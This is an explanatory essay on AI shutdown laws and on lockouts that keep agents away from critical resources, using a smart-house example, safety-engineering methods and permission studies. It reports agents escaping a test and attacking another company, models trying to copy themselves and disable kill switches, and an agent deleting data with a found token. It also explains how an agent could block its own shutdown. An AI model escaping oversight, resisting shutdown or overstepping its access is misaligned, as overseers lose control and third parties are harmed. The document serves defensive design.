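The Act allows such systems, subject to conditions. Suppliers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too much, disregard its output, and bring it to a halt "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. A company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

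The words "safe state" matter when a program controls equipment. Stopping a program that controls a cooling pump is safe only if the pump keeps running or the thing it cools also shuts down, and a stop button that only ends the program doesn't ensure either.

The agencies advising on OT think language models almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions, but the EU's AI Act would allow one to do so if its supplier and user met all the requirements. Those include accuracy and robustness, which a language model might struggle to demonstrate.

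The Act's high-risk category depends on a system's intended purpose, which leaves a gap that matters for lockouts. If a general coding agent found the password for a water company's pump controller in a file and used it, as the agent at PocketOS used a token, the duties for high-risk systems probably wouldn't apply, because nobody intended the agent as a safety component. Other rules might still require the company to protect the password. The Act also places no duties as a user on a private owner who runs an agent at home.

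The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them that July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for safety components of critical infrastructure now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts, start on 2 August 2028.

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly limits the state government's power to restrict private use of computers, but it also covers critical infrastructure controlled by AI. The original bill would have required anyone deploying an AI system that controls such infrastructure to be able to disable the system's control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time. The enacted law replaced that duty with a requirement for a reasonable risk management policy that takes account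 of a recognised framework.

One such framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends mechanisms to disengage or deactivate an AI system. A careful company in Montana may therefore set up a way to disconnect its AI. But Montana's law only requires the company to consider the framework, so it could write a policy that doesn't include a way to disconnect the AI.

### The American shutdown bills

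In July 2026, during a security test, OpenAI's agents broke out of their restricted environment and attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill on shutting down AI systems, in the U.S. House.

The bill covers systems developed using computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others as a service and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

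Covered companies would have to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop the model from processing requests
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- shut the system down

The department would also consider requiring graduated measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. Companies would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it.

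The department could order a company to act after deciding that a "covered incident" has occurred. Such incidents include interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, concealment from a monitoring system, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Another is "loss of control", when a system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. The bill's examples include altering safety restrictions without permission and gaining access to the model's own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

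A company that received an order would have to preserve the weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. It would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

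Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that each company would carry out a kill switch order itself, and that the government would have no direct access to the companies' servers.

Under the bill, structured testing doesn't count as a covered incident. The exemption makes sense for a laboratory that deliberately provokes bad behaviour, since otherwise every useful test could trigger a report. But the bill doesn't settle what happens when an agent breaks out of a test and damages someone else's systems. A company could argue that the test was still running. The government could reply that the bill describes red-teaming, its main example of structured testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the environment was no longer controlled. An escape from a test prompted the bill, so its sponsors have good reason to settle this.

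Ted Lieu's office has also said that the current bill wouldn't affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company can stop a model on its own servers, but not a copy running on someone else's computer.

Republican Senator John Kennedy has proposed an AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch. The companies would decide when to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy tried to advance the bill by unanimous consent on 16 September. Rand Paul, also a Republican, blocked the attempt by objecting, since a single objection is enough to defeat a unanimous consent request.

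Paul warned that an open-ended requirement could apply to ordinary software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into programs that analyse prescriptions. The House bill's thresholds partly address this concern, because few medical software firms would meet them. They don't protect a firm whose product depends on a covered model that somebody else shuts down. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the idea as another delay.

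Neither bill is law. The U.S. House of Representatives lists Lieu and Moran's bill as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July. Semafor reports that the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027 is a different one, which senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune are drafting. Cruz has said he is working on catastrophic biological and nuclear risks, so that bill may have little effect on an agent's access to routers or batteries.

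### Stopping an agent and keeping it away from a resource

A duty to be able to stop an agent does a different job from a duty to keep it away from a resource.

| | Stopping the agent | Keeping it away from the resource |
|---|---|---|
| What people must identify | The agent or model | The resource and the routes to it |
| When the measure takes effect | After someone notices a problem and decides to act | At each request, before anything happens |
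| Effect on the deletion at PocketOS | None on the deletion, which took nine seconds; it could have prevented further changes | The hosting company or the agent's account refuses the request |
| Effect on a harm that nobody foresaw | Can end it | None, unless an allowlist happens to exclude it |
| Effect on legitimate work | All of it stops | Only work that needs the resource stops |

An organisation needs both lockouts and a way for people to stop an agent. A lockout protects only the resources somebody thought to include, so people must be able to stop an agent that is damaging something else. But stopping an agent doesn't undo the damage it has already done, and a person can't stop a harmful action that finishes before they can react.

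The ability to stop an agent also depends on a lockout, because a kill switch that the agent can disable may fail when it is most urgently needed. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable the switch.

Suppose the owner of the example house is away and wants to stop the agent. The command goes from the owner's phone through the internet and the router to the server. It reaches an account with the right to stop the agent's service, and the process supervisor carries it out. If the agent can change the router's settings, it can block the command, and if it can change passwords on the server, it can lock the owner out. Neither has to be deliberate. For example, the agent could lock the owner out while tidying up old accounts.

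The service file for the house's agent creates another problem because it makes the server restart the agent whenever it stops. This is useful after a crash, but it also means that killing the agent's process stops the agent only for a moment. The owner has to stop the service itself, and the agent's account must have no right to start it again. For this reason, the router, the owner's account, the process supervisor and the service file all belong in the protected set, even if the agent would never harm them in any other way.

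The company that runs the model can stop the home's agent remotely, because the agent can't continue if the company's servers stop responding, whatever it has done to the router. This is the main advantage of the shutdown ability in the House bill. A shutdown wouldn't cancel automations the agent had already written into Home Assistant, or affect an agent that uses an open-weight model on the owner's own machine.

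The House bill counts interference with a shutdown as an incident, and the government would respond by ordering the company to act, possibly with another shutdown. If the model has disabled the company's shutdown mechanism, the company needs another way to stop it, such as cutting power to the servers. The duty to maintain the ability to stop a model therefore makes sense only if the switch is out of the model's reach. The bill doesn't state this requirement, but CISA could include it in the voluntary shutdown standards that it would have to publish within 180 days.

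A stop that needs no signal avoids part of the problem. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends credentials that expire after a set time, so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity". If the house agent's access to Home Assistant expired every evening unless the owner renewed it, a blocked router would end that access at the next expiry instead of prolonging it. This works only if the agent cannot renew the credential itself, and it does not stop bad commands sent before the credential expires.

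### Damage from a sudden shutdown

The most practical objection to shutdown orders is that stopping a model could disrupt critical services that depend on it. IT Brew raises this problem and asks whether the supplier or the customer's head of IT should have the authority to stop the model. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) also mentions companies' worries about keeping their operations going.

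In the house, this can happen even when the agent works correctly. At five o'clock on a winter afternoon, when electricity is expensive, the agent switches off the heating and plans to switch it back on at eight. At six, the company running the agent's model shuts it down because of an incident elsewhere. The heating stays off, and the pipes may freeze overnight.

The owner can prevent this without weakening the shutdown. A thermostat that enforces a minimum temperature would turn on the heating when the house got too cold. Home Assistant could also give each of the agent's changes an expiry time and restore the normal schedule at eight unless the agent renewed its request. Timed rollback on a router works similarly.

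The House bill requires the department to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, but only when it writes the general rules. Emergency orders must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, but that test doesn't require weighing the harm a shutdown would cause. A hospital or water company that relied on the model might get only as much notice as the AI company found practicable. Switching to an earlier version of the model could help, unless that version has the same fault.

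IT Brew also quotes Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security, who considers a universal switch "near impossible to implement today" and compares it to shutting down the internet worldwide. His objection is persuasive against a single switch for all AI, but less so against the House bill, which would require each large company to be able to stop its own models. He advises companies to control their own agents and defend their systems against everyone else's. That is good advice for the owner of a router or a database whatever Congress decides, because no federal order will arrive in time to stop an agent from deleting a volume.

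A company can find out what depends on an agent by holding a stand-down drill. It stops the agent at an agreed time and runs the service without it. A waterworks could begin with one pumping station for an hour, with experienced staff on site:

1. Stop the agent by the route that people would use in an emergency, and check that it stays off.
2. Look for commands that it left half finished, such as a pump waiting for a restart.
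3. Run the station with ordinary automation, then by hand.
4. Record which other services failed or slowed down, and how long it took someone to notice.
5. Restart the agent with its usual permissions, and check that it doesn't repeat old commands.

The drill tests the stop route and the fallback together, and it gives operators practice in the manual skills the agencies fear they will lose. Facebook's regional drills helped its staff recover in 2021, but the staff hadn't rehearsed losing the entire backbone at once. Similarly, if every pumping station used the same model, a drill at one station wouldn't prepare operators to lose the model at all of them at once.

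Drills in which a service runs without its agent cost money and can cause an outage, so a hospital would sensibly start with appointment reminders rather than ventilation. But if a service can't run without its agent for a planned hour with staff standing by, it is unlikely to keep running when the agent fails unexpectedly. Its operator should fix that dependence before giving the agent more control.

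## How to decide which resources an agent may never control

A stand-down drill shows which services depend on an agent. Deciding what to lock requires searching in the opposite direction, starting with the things people can't do without and tracing back to whatever keeps them working. Safety engineers have used similar searches for decades, though the official guidance on critical systems doesn't set one out.

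### Working backwards from a loss

The procedure has three steps:

1. List the resources whose loss would endanger people, disable the agent's host or enforcement point, or remove the means to stop the agent and recover from its mistakes.
2. Add everything those resources depend on, then everything the additions depend on, until a round adds nothing new.
3. Refuse any action that could harm anything on the finished list.

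Set notation makes the repetition clearer. Let P₀ be the starting list, and let D(p) be the resources that p directly depends on. Each round then gives:

Pᵢ₊₁ = Pᵢ ∪ {r : r ∈ D(p) for some p in Pᵢ}

The rounds must end, because each adds at least one item from a finite number of resources. The final set is the protected set, P. If E(a) is everything that action a could damage, switch off or weaken, directly or indirectly, the rule is:

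refuse a if E(a) ∩ P ≠ ∅

In words, the rule is to refuse the action if E(a) and P have anything in common. The notation is only an illustration, since nobody can write out E(a) in full for a real house.

The backward search resembles fault-tree analysis, which starts from one undesired event and looks for its causes. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) tells analysts to take the smallest possible step each time. If no water comes out of a tap, the immediate causes are that the tap is blocked or that no water reaches it. An analyst who jumps straight to a burst main may overlook a closed valve nearer the tap. Similarly, an owner who asks why the server might lose power should first look at what it is plugged into.

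System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) also starts from losses, but it covers commands as well as equipment. According to *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020), a hazard can arise when a command is given, when it is not given, when it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or when it stops too soon or lasts too long. Harm can occur even when every part works as designed. Leveson (2003) compared STPA with a fault tree and found STPA more complete, though she developed STPA herself.

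Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapt the method to agents in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*. They list the people an agent affects and what each person values, then define a loss for each value. In their example, a calendar agent moves a meeting and tells the user's colleagues that the reason is a medical appointment. Tracing power cables would not reveal that risk. In a house, the same exercise might show that a resident relies on an electric medical device, whose socket then belongs on the starting list.

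The analysis should include the lockout itself. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI-assisted safety tools and finds hazards such as a set of rules that changes between runs.

### Running the procedure on the example house

| Round | What enters the protected set | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Smoke alarm; the home battery's voltage and temperature limits | Their loss could endanger people |
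| Start | Server; the program that checks the Cedar policy; the policy file | They run the agent or enforce its limits |
| Start | Router; the owner's account; backups and logs | People need them to stop the agent and recover |
| 1 | Backup supply | It powers the server and the router |
| 2 | Smart plug | It charges the backup supply |
| 3 | The energy stored in the home battery; automations and message-broker rules that affect the plug | The battery feeds the plug in a power cut; the others can switch it off or let something else do so |
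| 4 | The battery's reserve floor, its capacity setting and the program that enforces the floor | They determine how much energy remains |
| 5 | Nothing | |

The plug joins the lockout list in the second round, even if nobody considers plugs dangerous. Classifying it by device type would have put it under "ask first", or under "free" if it appeared as a light. Someone still has to trace the cable from the backup supply to the wall to identify the plug.

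The search also needs a boundary. Here it stops at the electricity meter because the agent can't affect the grid. NASA recommends showing such boundaries on the fault tree, along with the assumptions about what lies outside them, so that someone can extend the analysis later.

Tracing backwards can miss permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Suppose the agent is allowed to write files in its working directory and start the nightly backup job. If that job runs every script in the directory under the owner's account, the agent can do anything the owner can.

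Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a way to search for such combinations. Each rule (S, T) means that an agent with every capability in S also gains those in T. Starting with the agent's permissions, C₀, the calculation adds T whenever S is already in the set:

Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ ∪ {T : (S, T) is a rule and S ⊆ Cᵢ}

If a forbidden capability appears, the permissions are unsafe together. Spera found steps that needed several capabilities at once in 42.6 percent of 900 recorded tool sequences from two public benchmarks. Such combinations are therefore common, but the figure doesn't measure how often they are dangerous. Spera has a commercial interest in the method, which is covered by a provisional patent, and acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. A household can do this search on paper. For a company with thousands of permissions, *Capability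 Safety as Datalog* (2026) relates the same rules to Datalog, a database query language, which suggests that existing query software could run the search.

### When the set grows to include everything

During a power cut, every lamp in the house draws on the home battery, so applying the third step strictly would stop the agent from turning on a light. The agent would then be of little use.

Part of the trouble is that failure is vaguely defined. NASA advises defining it by exact criteria, for example that a cooling system must keep two of its three pumps running for 12 hours. Suppose the owner decides that the server and router must run for ten hours after the grid fails. The backup supply can do that alone, even with a 60-watt load, so the energy in the home battery leaves the protected set and the lamps no longer matter. The battery's voltage and temperature limits stay in the set because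 they prevent fires.

An owner who wants a longer reserve can instead have the inverter disconnect the lamps during a power cut.

Adding an independent second path can also make it acceptable for the agent to control a resource. Fault-tree analysts look for minimal cut sets, which PTC's *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA) Overview* defines as the smallest sets of events that together cause the undesired event. Switching off the plug is now a cut set by itself. If the owner fits a transfer switch with two power feeds and connects the second to an ordinary socket, the server and router lose power only if both feeds fail. The agent could then control the plug, provided it can't affect the socket. More generally, every minimal cut set should include at least one event that the agent can't cause.

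The two feeds must not share a breaker, and someone has to notice if the second one fails, because the plug is then the only source again. This is too much trouble for one plug in a cupboard. Replacing the smart plug with an ordinary socket costs less and removes the agent's control altogether. A second path makes more sense where the agent's control is valuable, as with a company's pumps or network links.

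Narrowing the agent's permitted actions also helps, such as letting it raise the battery floor but not lower it below the owner's minimum. If the protected set still covers most of what the agent needs, the job probably doesn't suit an agent. Doshi and colleagues accept that some high-stakes settings may call for excluding agents entirely.

### Choosing between never, ask first, fixed limits and free

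An agent may never take actions that could harm the protected set. For other actions, *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests sorting them by how much damage they could do and whether people can undo them. The agent may take low-risk actions without approval, and a person decides on the others.

The choice between "ask first" and a fixed limit also depends on whether a person has time to judge the request before harm occurs and whether a program can check the limit exactly. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, gives the example of a water-treatment agent that must keep a reservoir between two levels, never exceed a set pressure, and refer anything else to a person. A program can check the pressure limit by comparing two numbers, but it can't reliably decide whether an email is tactful.

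| Action | Worst plausible result | Can people undo it? | Time for a person to judge | Can a program check it exactly? | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off a lamp | A dark room | Yes, at once | Not needed | Not needed | Free |
| Set the heating | Burst pipes | Not after they burst | Hours, if someone is paying attention | Yes, with a temperature range | Fixed limits |
| Email a repair company | A wasted visit or leaked personal details | No | As long as necessary | No | Ask first |
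| Turn off the backup plug | The server and router lose power | Only someone at home can | Hours, if someone notices | Yes, by always refusing | Never |

The first factor to consider is how severe a mistake would be. If it would be serious and permanent, and neither a person nor a program can check the action in time, the setting should be "never", even for a resource outside the protected set.

Finer categories fit the risks better but need more upkeep. A few groups of devices are enough for a house. A company that gives each of 5,000 machines its own category will probably have many out-of-date entries within a year.

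### An emergency that only the agent notices

Suppose the home battery overheats while everyone is out. The agent detects the rising temperature and tries to disconnect the battery, but the lockout blocks the command. The lockout then contributes to the harm, because blocking a necessary command can be as dangerous as allowing a wrong one.

The best reply is to give the emergency job to a simpler device. The *STPA Handbook* includes safety constraints for limiting a loss after a hazard has occurred, but doesn't specify which device should meet them. According to Thomas (2018), a dedicated computer on the Boeing 787 monitors the battery bay for smoke and operates fans and valves to vent it. In the example house, the battery management system can open the relay itself. It works without the internet, and no email can stop it from acting. The protected set then has to include the system, the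 relay and their power supply.

The owner could also allow a one-way action, where the agent may open the battery's relay but only a person standing beside it can close it again. A mistaken or malicious request would then leave the house without its battery until someone came home, but the server and router would keep running on the grid or the backup supply. This exception is reasonable in the example house, but would be a bad one if someone's medical device ran on the battery.

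Disconnecting a lithium battery may not stop a fire that has already started inside its cells, so warning people matters more than cutting the power. An agent with read-only access to the battery can still warn them.

Even with these measures, a lockout may someday block the one action that would have helped in an emergency nobody foresaw. Designers who accept this risk judge that an agent with unrestricted control would cause emergencies, by acting on a false reading or a planted instruction, more often than it would be the only thing able to end one.

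### Approvals that people give without reading

"Ask first" works only if people read the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of the commands are harmless, so this rate alone is little evidence that users approve without reading. Anthropic therefore paid for a study in which 1,053 professional testers did coding work, and one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command.

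The testers refused dangerous commands 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time. They refused about 17 percent early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used the results to justify making Auto Mode, its automatic reviewer, the default. The testers were also working in a test environment, where they had nothing of their own to lose. But even if careful owners refused three times as often, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

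Writing the rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent for a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things.

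That group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up for approval. Overall, it blocked about 40 percent of unrequested actions, compared with about 60 percent for a group that had to approve every action separately. The two groups felt similarly in control. The study was small, part of the assignment to groups wasn't random, and the lounge pass was simulated, so nobody stood to lose money. Even so, the result suggests that an owner who sets everything to "ask first" may still approve many actions they never requested.

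Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that people may keep approving an agent's requests out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, rather than because they trust it more. The design of the prompts is partly responsible. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that the most common kind, a raw one-line command, also gives people the least information. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it shows them, but 3 percent of individual permission requests. They may reject many plans because the work is poor rather than dangerous, but they do seem to read them.

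An owner can use "ask first" sparingly and have each request explain what the action would do. "Turn off switch.backup_plug?" is easy to approve without thinking. The owner has a reason to refuse if the request includes "This plug charges the backup supply for the server and router. They may lose power in ten hours, and you would have to come home to fix it." The enforcement point should write that text from the owner's notes, since an agent that has misunderstood what the plug does would describe it wrongly.

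Auto Mode uses a model as the reviewer, so fatigue doesn't affect its decisions, and it blocked 89 percent of the commands in the tester study. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and advises against using the mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. The reviewer now has "hard deny" rules for actions it should never approve, but these aren't a lockout because a model applies them and a user can leave the mode.

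### Missing entries and limits that people switch off

A list of protected resources can make an owner careless about resources it omits. Anthropic's engineers say of their own list of overly broad permissions that "any list will inevitably be incomplete". Yan also tested a language model that sorted tools into categories based on their descriptions. A simulated "never" rule that used those categories missed 14 percent of the tools it should have blocked.

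Refusing by default protects devices the owner forgot, but not a device the owner permits without knowing what depends on it. The owner therefore still needs backups and a way to stop the agent, however complete the list seems. A long list is also no reason to grant more permissions elsewhere.

Strict limits can also fail because people remove them. Anthropic found that 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 41 of them, a sandbox blocked legitimate tasks or left exposed files unprotected. Some programs respond to a blocked command by offering to run it outside the sandbox, and after enough of these offers users turn the sandbox off. The drop in agents' success that Boundary-Bench measured gives users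 another reason to turn it off.

An owner can reduce the temptation by blocking only the actions that must be blocked and making other mistakes easy to undo. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and reversed it, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, about 99 percent of the time, and interrupted the user less.

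That approach works for files, but it can't recall an email or restart a router. Even among the file incidents with a known outcome, 40 percent caused permanent loss, though people probably report disasters more often than near-misses.

### Testing a lockout safely

A safe test checks the decision on a dangerous command without running the command. Anthropic's tester study changed only the text of the prompt, so approving the dangerous command had no harmful effect. An owner can likewise give Cedar a written request and read its decision with no device connected.

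Doshi and colleagues tested their rules before building anything to enforce them. They described the calendar agent's tools in Alloy, a modelling language whose analyser searches every sequence of steps up to a chosen length. Without rules, it quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With them, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. Such a search can find a bad rule, but not a wiring mistake or a second route to the device, so the house also needs a physical test:

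1. Connect a lamp to a spare smart plug, add the plug to the protected group, and send the "off" command from the agent's account. The lamp should stay on.
2. Try the other routes: a script, a group, a new name for the plug, a message through the broker and any second tool server.
3. Stop the program that checks the policy and send the command again. It should still fail.
4. Try some permitted actions, such as dimming a light, to confirm that they work.
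5. With someone at home, move the backup supply to an ordinary socket and repeat the first two steps on the real plug. If the lockout fails, the relay clicks and nothing loses power.

A small program should send the test commands instead of the agent, because the lockout goes untested if the model declines to try. The owner should repeat the test after every software update and whenever a new device arrives.

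### Who may change a lockout

Adding a resource to the protected set should be easier and faster than removing one. Anyone in the house could lock a device immediately. Unlocking it could require the owner's account, on a phone or computer that the agent can't use, and take effect a day later. People usually want to loosen a limit in the middle of a blocked task, when they are least inclined to consider the risks of letting the agent control a device such as the router.

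The agent may draft a change but not apply it. In a company, someone other than the person waiting for the task should review the change, as happens at the cloud provider Malik and colleagues describe.

Some exceptions are legitimate. For example, the owner may need to control the backup supply's plug from a phone for an hour while replacing the supply. The owner can do this from their own account without unlocking anything for the agent. If the agent does need temporary access, the permission should expire automatically.

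Changes to the house can matter as much as changes to the policy. Suppose an owner fitted the transfer switch, let the agent control the plug, and later wants to use the second socket for a freezer. That would make the plug the only source of power again, so the plug should go back on the list before the freezer is plugged in.
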